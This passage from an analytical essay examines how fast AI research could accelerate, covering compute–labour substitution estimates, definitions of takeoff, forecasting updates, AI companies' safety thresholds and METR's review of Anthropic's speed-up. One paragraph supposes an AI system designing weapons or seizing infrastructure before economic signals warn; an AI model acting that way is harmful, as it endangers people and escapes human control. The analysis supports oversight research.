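The condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 3 with a labour weight of one-third. Among the estimates from other fields, only the one for SAT solvers is above 3. If σ is below 1, compute eventually caps research effort, and growth can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

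A cap can still allow a great deal of progress. With σ at 0.8, research effort could rise up to 16-fold. If none of the extra work were duplicated, a year's progress would take about three weeks.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In the first specification, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes.

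The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet companies didn't shift their spending towards labour. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the economic model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

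Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for the same company and year puts experiments at nine times the compute of final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second result could be badly wrong.

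The first result is also less robust than the paper suggests. The paper describes its robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but calculating compute prices differently lowered σ to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1.

People who expect an explosion reply that researchers can choose experiments more carefully or run smaller ones. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed supply of chips could run a growing number of them. There is no such gain in Whitfill and Wu's second specification, because better algorithms also make the best model more powerful, and experiments must grow to match it. A company could avoid this limit by testing ideas on small models, provided the results also held for large ones.

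Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. AI systems doing research might be better than people at predicting which ideas will work. If they kept improving at this, compute would be less of a bottleneck than either estimate implies.

### What past data cannot separate

Every estimate for AI has to account for staff and compute growing at the same time. Staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Dividing progress by growth in staff alone therefore attributes gains from chips to researchers. Dividing it by growth in all the inputs gives the return to expanding them together, which doesn't show what more labour would achieve with the same chips.

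Headcount is also a poor measure of research effort. Whitfill and Wu's figures include sales and operations staff. Counting authors gives a student writing a first paper the same weight as a leading researcher. If a company lowers its hiring standards as it grows, real effort rises more slowly than headcount, and the estimate of r is too low. The estimate also depends on how the field is defined, because the number of people working on a few leading chess engines can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general.

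Progress in a field may attract researchers as well as result from their work, because people join a field when it looks promising. To isolate the effect of research on progress, Erdil and colleagues looked for something that changed the amount of research without otherwise affecting progress, but they found nothing suitable.

The hardest step is applying estimates based on human labour to AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a single quantity, and so assume that historical returns to human research also apply to AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects that this assumption combines. Better technology lets a given amount of compute do more AI research, and it also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share shrinks slowly, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research, however many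 AI researchers there are. Data from a period when people did nearly all the research can't show how fast the share will shrink.

### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and share. The most useful for estimating r are:

| Figure | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models since 2024, including post-training | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing |
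| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | How much progress depends on growing compute |
| Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separated | How fast human research effort is growing |
| Compute spent on experiments, by research area | Whether experiments are a bottleneck |
| Compute spent on running AI researchers | How fast AI research effort is growing |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | An independent check on growth in effort |

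Spending shares matter because Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in effort as the spending-weighted average of growth in its inputs. If a third of spending goes to staff, which grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rest goes to chips, which grow 3.3-fold, total effort grows threefold. If efficiency also grows threefold, r is 1.

Suppose the compute for AI researchers grows 100-fold in a year. If that compute accounts for 5 per cent of spending, total effort grows 3.6-fold and the ratio falls to 0.86. At 20 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.61. Growth would be far from steady in both cases, so the ratio would probably understate r. Nobody can calculate the ratio without knowing the share of spending that goes to this compute.

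The ideal evidence for σ would be an experiment that gave research teams random amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The change in that question may be too small for the answers to be informative. With equal weights in the CES formula, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33 per cent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if σ is 2, a difference that few managers could judge reliably. It would be better to ask about a tenfold increase in researchers, which would raise effort 1.8-fold in the first case and 4.3-fold in the second.

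## Takeoff defined by duration and economic output

Nobody yet knows whether the returns to AI research are above or below 1. Some definitions avoid that question by timing the change without explaining what drives it. They usually call the change "takeoff", which AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, loosely describes as AI going from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Some measure the time between two levels of capability, and others use an economic series such as world output.

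### Starting and stopping the clock

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The classification doesn't depend on the cause, so a takeoff could count as fast because of a sudden supply of chips, even if no machine had improved another.

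AI Impacts points out that the criteria for when a takeoff has occurred are usually ambiguous. Suppose AI matches an average office worker 12 years before superintelligence arrives, but matches the best scientists only eight months before. The takeoff is slow if measured from the first milestone and moderate if measured from the second.

Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* uses more definite endpoints. It measures takeoff from when AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of them. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson predicted that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The blog compares such a takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which is very steep but has no sudden jumps.

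Davidson's interval depends on what AI could do, so slow adoption doesn't affect it. But measuring it requires judging AI's ability at every task, including tasks no company has tried to automate.

A small disagreement about the level of automation that marks the end of takeoff could become a large disagreement about its speed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that people work only on the research tasks AI can't do. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, the human labour available for each remaining task rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 2 at 50 per cent, 10 at 90 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. In this model, going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore multiplies human labour per task by 10, as much as going from zero to 90 per cent does.

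### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that requires no judgement about what AI can do. Under this test, takeoff is slow if there is a "complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output must grow by an average of 19 per cent a year to double in four years. At 3 per cent a year, doubling takes about 23 years.

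Christiano expected a slow takeoff. He argued that weaker versions of a powerful AI system are easier to build, so they should come first, and that they would already be valuable enough to raise growth a lot.

The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without this requirement, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because if output doubles in one year, it has also at least doubled over the four years ending on the same date, unless it fell in the first three.

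In a simple model, whether takeoff is slow or fast depends on how quickly AI's output grows. AI's output adds to that of the rest of the economy, which grows by 3 per cent a year. If AI's output triples every year, the four-year doubling finishes about two months before the one-year doubling starts, so takeoff is slow, though it would still feel extremely fast to anyone living through it. If AI's output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling starts about four months before the four-year doubling finishes, so takeoff is fast.

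### Years of progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden (2025) instead measure the size of a software intelligence explosion by how many years of AI progress at the recent pace fit into a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same idea to technology in general and argues that AI will probably produce a century of progress in less than a decade. At that pace, the bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project.

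The table below applies Christiano's test and the compression measure to the same invented world. At the old pace of AI progress, effective compute rose tenfold each year, so a thousandfold rise counts as three years of progress. World output starts at 100 and had been growing by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | Output growth | World output | Rise in effective compute | Years of AI progress at the old pace |
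|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 10-fold | 1 |
| 2 | 4% | 107 | 30-fold | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8% | 116 | 1,000-fold | 3 |
| 4 | 15% | 133 | 100,000-fold | 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 166 | 100-fold | 2 |
| 6 | 40% | 233 | 10-fold | 1 |
| 7 | 60% | 373 | 5-fold | 0.7 |
| 8 | 110% | 782 | 3-fold | 0.5 |

If three years of AI progress in one year counts as an explosion, it happens in year 3, when output is growing by only 8 per cent. Christiano's test gives no result until year 8, the first calendar year in which output doubles. Output had already more than doubled between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, so takeoff counts as slow. By year 8, AI is improving at half its earlier pace, and the economy is growing fast because companies are using the AI they already have.

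Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one, but in the invented world it doesn't. The first two-year period in which output doubles falls between the end of year 4 and the end of year 7, and at the end of year 5 output is still only 1.8 times its level eight years earlier. This takeoff is therefore slow on the four-and-one version of the test but fast on the eight-and-two version.

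The compression measure has a similar problem with its baseline. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute for pretraining grows more than tenfold a year, or more than thirtyfold if improvements made after pretraining are included. Against a thirtyfold baseline, the thousandfold rise in year 3 is only two years of progress, so the explosion would not start until year 4. Anyone using the measure should fix the baseline in advance, particularly because recent progress has been faster than the long-run average.

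### The AI 2027 multiplier

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, describes a takeoff at a fictional company, OpenBrain. By mid-2027 the company has automated most of its research and reached a "progress multiplier" of 10, meaning its algorithmic research goes ten times as fast as it would without AI.

The multiplier compares research with a hypothetical present without AI, whereas compression compares progress with the actual past. The two can differ a lot. If algorithms improve threefold a year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, making only the algorithmic part ten times faster produces about 4.8 years of total progress in one year. The multiplier is closer to Good's idea because it excludes growth in chips, but nobody can observe how fast the same company would progress without AI.

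The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly, in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent.

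In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) again moved its forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. At that milestone, a leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to forecast this milestone from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Their simple model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 therefore rises from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

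That date depends heavily on the current uplift, which is poorly known. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. If the uplift started at 1.04, reaching the milestone would take 8.9 doublings and happen about two years later. The group has also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, so the multiplier is hard to assess even in hindsight.

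The latest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. They now all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. At roughly that point, a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. A change this large is reasonable if METR's estimate is right, but that estimate is very uncertain.

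### What forecasters expected

In a pilot survey published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting other events (METR, 2025). Respondents estimated the probability that, before 2029, effective compute would rise as much within two years as it had in the six years to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters.

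This is a compression test that requires three years of progress per year for two years. If effective compute grew tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, it grew a millionfold in those six years, and it would have to grow that much again in two years to pass. In the invented world, years 3 and 4 pass this test easily.

METR also described the threshold informally as repeating the past three years of AI progress, up to GPT-5, every year. This version is probably harder to meet, because those three years include the apparent speed-up in 2024, while the period covered by the formal question ends just before it.

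The question would be difficult to score because a hypothetical panel of experts would have to use two models' relative economic value to judge when they were equally good. An enormous surge in chip purchases could also satisfy the definition in principle, but both groups thought this unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after pretraining.

When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18 per cent, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5 per cent. The groups still disagreed about what acceleration would do to the world. Experts gave each of four extreme outcomes, such as global energy consumption doubling in a year, a median probability above 18 per cent, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5 per cent. The gap remained even when they supposed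 a tenfold acceleration. With 18 participants, the exact figures mean little, but they show that people who agree about the speed of AI progress can still disagree sharply about its economic effects.

Other surveys ask when AI will reach a milestone, not how fast it will improve around then, so their answers are compatible with a takeoff of any length. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked in 2026 when AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens at all, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

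CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, addresses acceleration directly. Some observers thought automated research might lead to rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The participants disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an explosion in ordinary economic statistics. He defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. At that rate output doubles in 3.8 years, which is almost the same as Christiano's four-year doubling.

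In the model, people produce output with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software. As with compute and labour in AI research, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, the other inputs eventually limit production. With an elasticity above 1, information capital comes to dominate production, and growth keeps accelerating because this capital helps to produce more of itself. With an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years.

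Nordhaus applied six tests to US data:

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour (elasticity above 1) | Elasticity close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
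| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly, then was nearly constant | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers themselves fell | Positive |
| Productivity surges outside the technology sector, which would reveal gains the statistics miss | No broad surge | Negative |

Even the positive results implied a distant date. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income, which would happen around 2100 if the recent trend continued. An earlier version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015), also tested whether wages were accelerating, because the model predicts that they eventually grow extremely fast. Growth in real pay across the economy had instead slowed, from 2.0 per cent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 per cent a year from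 2000 to 2013.

These tests concern a different process from the one Good described. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out, growth accelerates in the simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. If progress is measured by the 10 per cent improvement in capital, every year contains exactly one year of progress, so the compression measure would never detect an explosion. Conversely, the tests could all be negative while AI was rapidly improving itself inside a few companies.

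Evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the economy as a whole may not rule out explosive growth either. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a model in which output becomes infinite in finite time without assuming such easy replacement. In the model, data makes capital more productive at individual tasks, where machines can fully replace people, and this effect eventually dominates.

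The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and drops the ones on substitution and unmeasured productivity, which are hard to track. It also drops the ratio of capital to output, because capital-driven growth could lower the ratio as each machine produced more. Nordhaus's negative result on that ratio may therefore not be evidence against a singularity.

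On 1 July 2026, two of the lab's 12 indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation. These were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Four indicators showed mild evidence, and six were neutral, including growth in output and productivity. The lab saw "no decisive evidence".

The lab compares each indicator with what it would expect if the long-run trend had gone flat in 2010, so an indicator that has simply kept rising since then can count as "strong" evidence. Both strong indicators were continuing old trends. Even if nothing has changed since 2010, about a fifth of indicators should reach at least "mild" by chance. Six of the 12 reached it, which is more than a fifth, but several of the indicators measure closely related things.

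### Why output is a late signal

Governments already publish output figures, and no AI company controls them. But output can rise before AI is useful, because building a data centre itself counts as output. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that about 90 per cent of US growth in the first half of 2025 came from data centres and related investment. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that productivity gains were close to zero without the effect of such investment.

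Economists therefore disagree about what the recent figures mean. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investments. Several months later, the tracker from the Stanford lab he directs found no break in labour productivity. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* warns against reading too much into the data, and notes that the Congressional Budget Office has already started to include gains from AI in its forecasts.

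More often, output will probably lag behind capability. Companies took years or decades to learn to use steam and electricity. Output can also stay low after adoption if people spend mostly on things AI doesn't improve. Nordhaus found that the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to make up a slightly smaller share of consumer spending, which holds back overall growth a little.

The delay matters most if AI is dangerous. An AI system that could design weapons or take control of important infrastructure might do so while the economy was still growing by 3 per cent a year, and Christiano's test would then give no warning. Measures of capability could give a warning, but they depend on disputed baselines, hypothetical comparisons or private company data. A forecaster could reduce the problem by predicting both kinds of measure and the delay between them, for example three years of AI progress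 in a single year by 2028, and 10 per cent world economic growth within four years after that. If only the first prediction came true, the forecaster would have been right about AI research but wrong about its effect on the economy.

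## Thresholds for AI-accelerated research at AI companies

World output may double too late to serve as a warning. AI companies can look for an earlier sign by tracking whether their own research is speeding up because AI does more of it. Several have written thresholds for this speedup into their safety policies.

Anthropic's threshold is in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to what its models can do. The version in force since July 2026 refers to "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions:

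1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The plausible cause is AI automating the research, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

The second condition brings the threshold closer to Good's idea than a test of speed alone would be, because a company can't meet that condition just by buying chips faster. The threshold also covers acceleration before full automation. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that possibility.

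But the threshold measures only whether progress has become faster and why, not whether the acceleration sustains itself. Suppose two companies keep their chips and staff fixed, and both start out gaining 15 points a year on a capability index. With AI help, the first company's annual gain rises to 30 points the next year and stays there, while the second's rises to 20 the next year, then 27, then 36. The first company meets the threshold two years before the second, although only the second is still accelerating.

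The word "expects" is a sensible precaution, since a company that waits for a full year of data may respond a year late. But it also makes the threshold harder to check, because an expectation with no date can't turn out to be wrong.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind set different thresholds in their 2025 policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a lower level for AI whose help, relative to 2024, is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Its higher level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or several months of progress at a pace that produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) has one level for AI progress substantially faster than historical rates and another for AI that can fully replace any Google team working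 on AI, at a similar cost.

A company progressing at twice its old pace would therefore meet Anthropic's speed condition but not OpenAI's fivefold one. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on what "substantially" means. OpenAI requires the speed-up to last several months, which rules out a brief spurt, but a constant fivefold speed-up would qualify, so this threshold doesn't test for self-sustaining acceleration either.

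### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's 5 November 2026 assessment is the best outside evidence on Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic invited METR to examine its data while preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

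METR called its access unprecedented, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. That access included figures from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

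METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
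| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

A factor of 1.9 means Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses give anything from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old pace. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

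METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. So even if progress became exactly twice as fast, meeting the threshold would depend on whether AI has to cause the whole doubling or only most of it. The words "plausibly due to AI" suggest that most of it is enough.

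METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. The redactions cover intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a reasonable motive, but outsiders would need this information to estimate the returns to research. METR published the graph behind the 1.9 figure, so outsiders can at least argue about it, but they have to take the 80 per cent figure almost entirely on trust. METR admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

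The AECI also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on more and more of the benchmarks.

### Just under two

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read both the public and private versions of the report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below a factor of two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

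METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". This seems right, because estimates for the same company range from 1.1 to 2.9 and are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording would also have made readers think that Anthropic was further from its threshold than it was. "Roughly two" is also consistent with the judgement in METR's review that the July models might already have crossed the threshold.

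In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the filing to say that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the observed speed-up was already enough to meet the threshold.

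Nobody outside Anthropic knows what it expects, but the company could make the expectation testable by publishing a number. The recent AECI trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year. If Anthropic predicted a gain of at least 30 points in 2027, a gain of 18 would show that the prediction was wrong.

Other people's expectations have been too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. About six weeks before METR published, Anthropic estimated in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times.

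### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The first separates algorithms from chips. The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up to that of effective compute. Write g_T for the first and g_A for the second, both continuously compounded. If total growth doubles while g_T stays the same, efficiency has to supply all the extra growth:

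speed-up in algorithmic progress = 2 + g_T / g_A

Cotra puts this at about 2.5 to 3. The figure is 3.4 if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency grows threefold, and 2.7 if efficiency grows tenfold. Cotra then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it.

The second step separates labour from experiments, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and AI has not given them more of it. Cotra assumes that research effort is the square root of labour times experimental compute, which gives the two equal weight and is the case σ = 1 in the formula that Whitfill and Wu used. With compute fixed, making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

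The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and human staff are growing no faster than before, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift has to be about 10, though "substantially more or less is plausible".

Cotra describes an uplift of 10 as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This speeds up research more than having ten times as many researchers would, because extra people duplicate one another's work. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier examples, matching a tenfold speed-up would take about 46 times as many people.

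The general point that a doubling of progress implies a much larger uplift to labour is convincing. The figure of 10 is much less certain, because the last two steps depend heavily on their assumptions.

The second step is to assume that compute and labour are harder to substitute for each other. With σ at 0.8, tripling the pace takes 14 times the labour instead of 9. With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour could even double the pace, so AI labour could not have caused a threefold speed-up.

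The third step matters even more. If research inputs were already tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and no work is duplicated, keeping algorithmic progress at twice its old pace for six months requires a 12-fold uplift by the end, and keeping it at three times the old pace requires an 81-fold uplift. A tenfold uplift is therefore consistent with the bottom of Cotra's range for algorithmic progress but not the top, unless the speed-up from AI began only about a month earlier.

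### Asking the researchers

Cotra finds some support for the figure in informal estimates from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. However, people are poor judges of their own uplift. METR reviewed the February risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

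Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends asking employees who understand exactly what the different kinds of uplift mean, even if they are not a representative sample. This would reduce confusion about definitions but do less to reduce wishful thinking, since the people who have thought most about uplift may also be the most enthusiastic about AI.

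Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, made another estimate by putting the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output into several standard economic models. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the models imply that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the code. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader described a team that now tests far more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Code that once took too much effort to be worth writing can now be written and thrown away. An eightfold increase may therefore include a lot of code that has little value.

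### What the speed-up means for the loop

A tenfold uplift would bring full automation of AI research closer, but it would not settle whether progress would then keep accelerating. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation much sooner than before, but has updated only moderately on whether the acceleration would continue, which "could still go either way".

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links, which correspond to the elasticities that have to multiply to more than 1 for acceleration to sustain itself:

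| Link | What METR's findings suggest | Davidson's update |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Labour rose a lot while capability rose by about two years' worth of progress | Much stronger |
| More labour raises total research effort | Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute | Slightly stronger |
| More research effort makes AI more capable | Some of the speed-up came from progress getting easier | A bit stronger |

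Davidson remains most doubtful about the second link. METR's result counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. But compute might still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a doubling is too small to reveal such a cap. Anthropic's compute was also still growing, so the result can't show what would happen if that growth stopped. If many new algorithms work only at ever larger scales, progress might slow a lot. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

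The third link contains an argument against sceptics who accept that progress has become faster but deny that AI is the reason. If hiring and experimental compute did not speed up either, the same effort must be producing more progress than before. The returns to research are then higher than people thought, which also makes an explosion more likely. A sceptic could still reply that some other input grew faster, and only Anthropic has the data to settle that.

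A rough calculation supports Davidson's caution. Suppose the labour uplift rose from 1 to 10 over the past year, while the AECI rose by 29 points. With Cotra's equal weights, total research effort rose by the square root of 10, or 3.2-fold, which is about 4 per cent per point. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, research effort must rise by about 15 per cent per point for the loop to sustain itself, or 7 per cent if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. So even a tenfold uplift could leave the loop too weak to sustain itself, if points on the two indices are about the same size.

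The result changes if the uplift is recent. If all of it came in the last 10 points, effort rose by about 12 per cent per point, which is enough on the tenfold figure. The timing of the uplift therefore matters as much as its size, and the public version of METR's assessment contains very little information about timing.

### Did AI cause it?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues for a serious alternative to METR's attribution to AI, which is that Anthropic may just have caught up with something OpenAI did earlier. Progress at the frontier roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also doubled in speed. On the sparse public data, the pattern looks similar, with a roughly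 straight line that suddenly steepens and then stays roughly straight.

AI agents in 2024 were too weak for anyone to credit them with that year's doubling. If large-scale training on reasoning caused it, the same kind of training could explain Anthropic's doubling about a year later. Epoch AI likewise attributed the acceleration it found in April 2026 to reasoning models. The frontier as a whole has not sped up twice and is not moving at four times its original pace.

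This is a strong objection to reading the 1.9 as a measure of AI's help. METR partly accepts it, since it thinks non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. METR's claim is about why progress is still fast now, and the evidence for that is redacted. The two explanations also imply different trends. If Anthropic switched once to a better training method, its trend should stay straight or flatten as the gains run out, whereas if AI researchers are the cause and keep improving, the trend should get steeper.

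Anthropic's Mythos models raise a related doubt because they belong to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. Anthropic's index had been rising by 13.6 points a year, according to the company's own fit, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend. Opus 4.7, a later but smaller model, scored only about one point above it. A single jump of 5.8 points would make one year's progress about 1.4 times the usual amount, and progress would return to its usual rate the next year.

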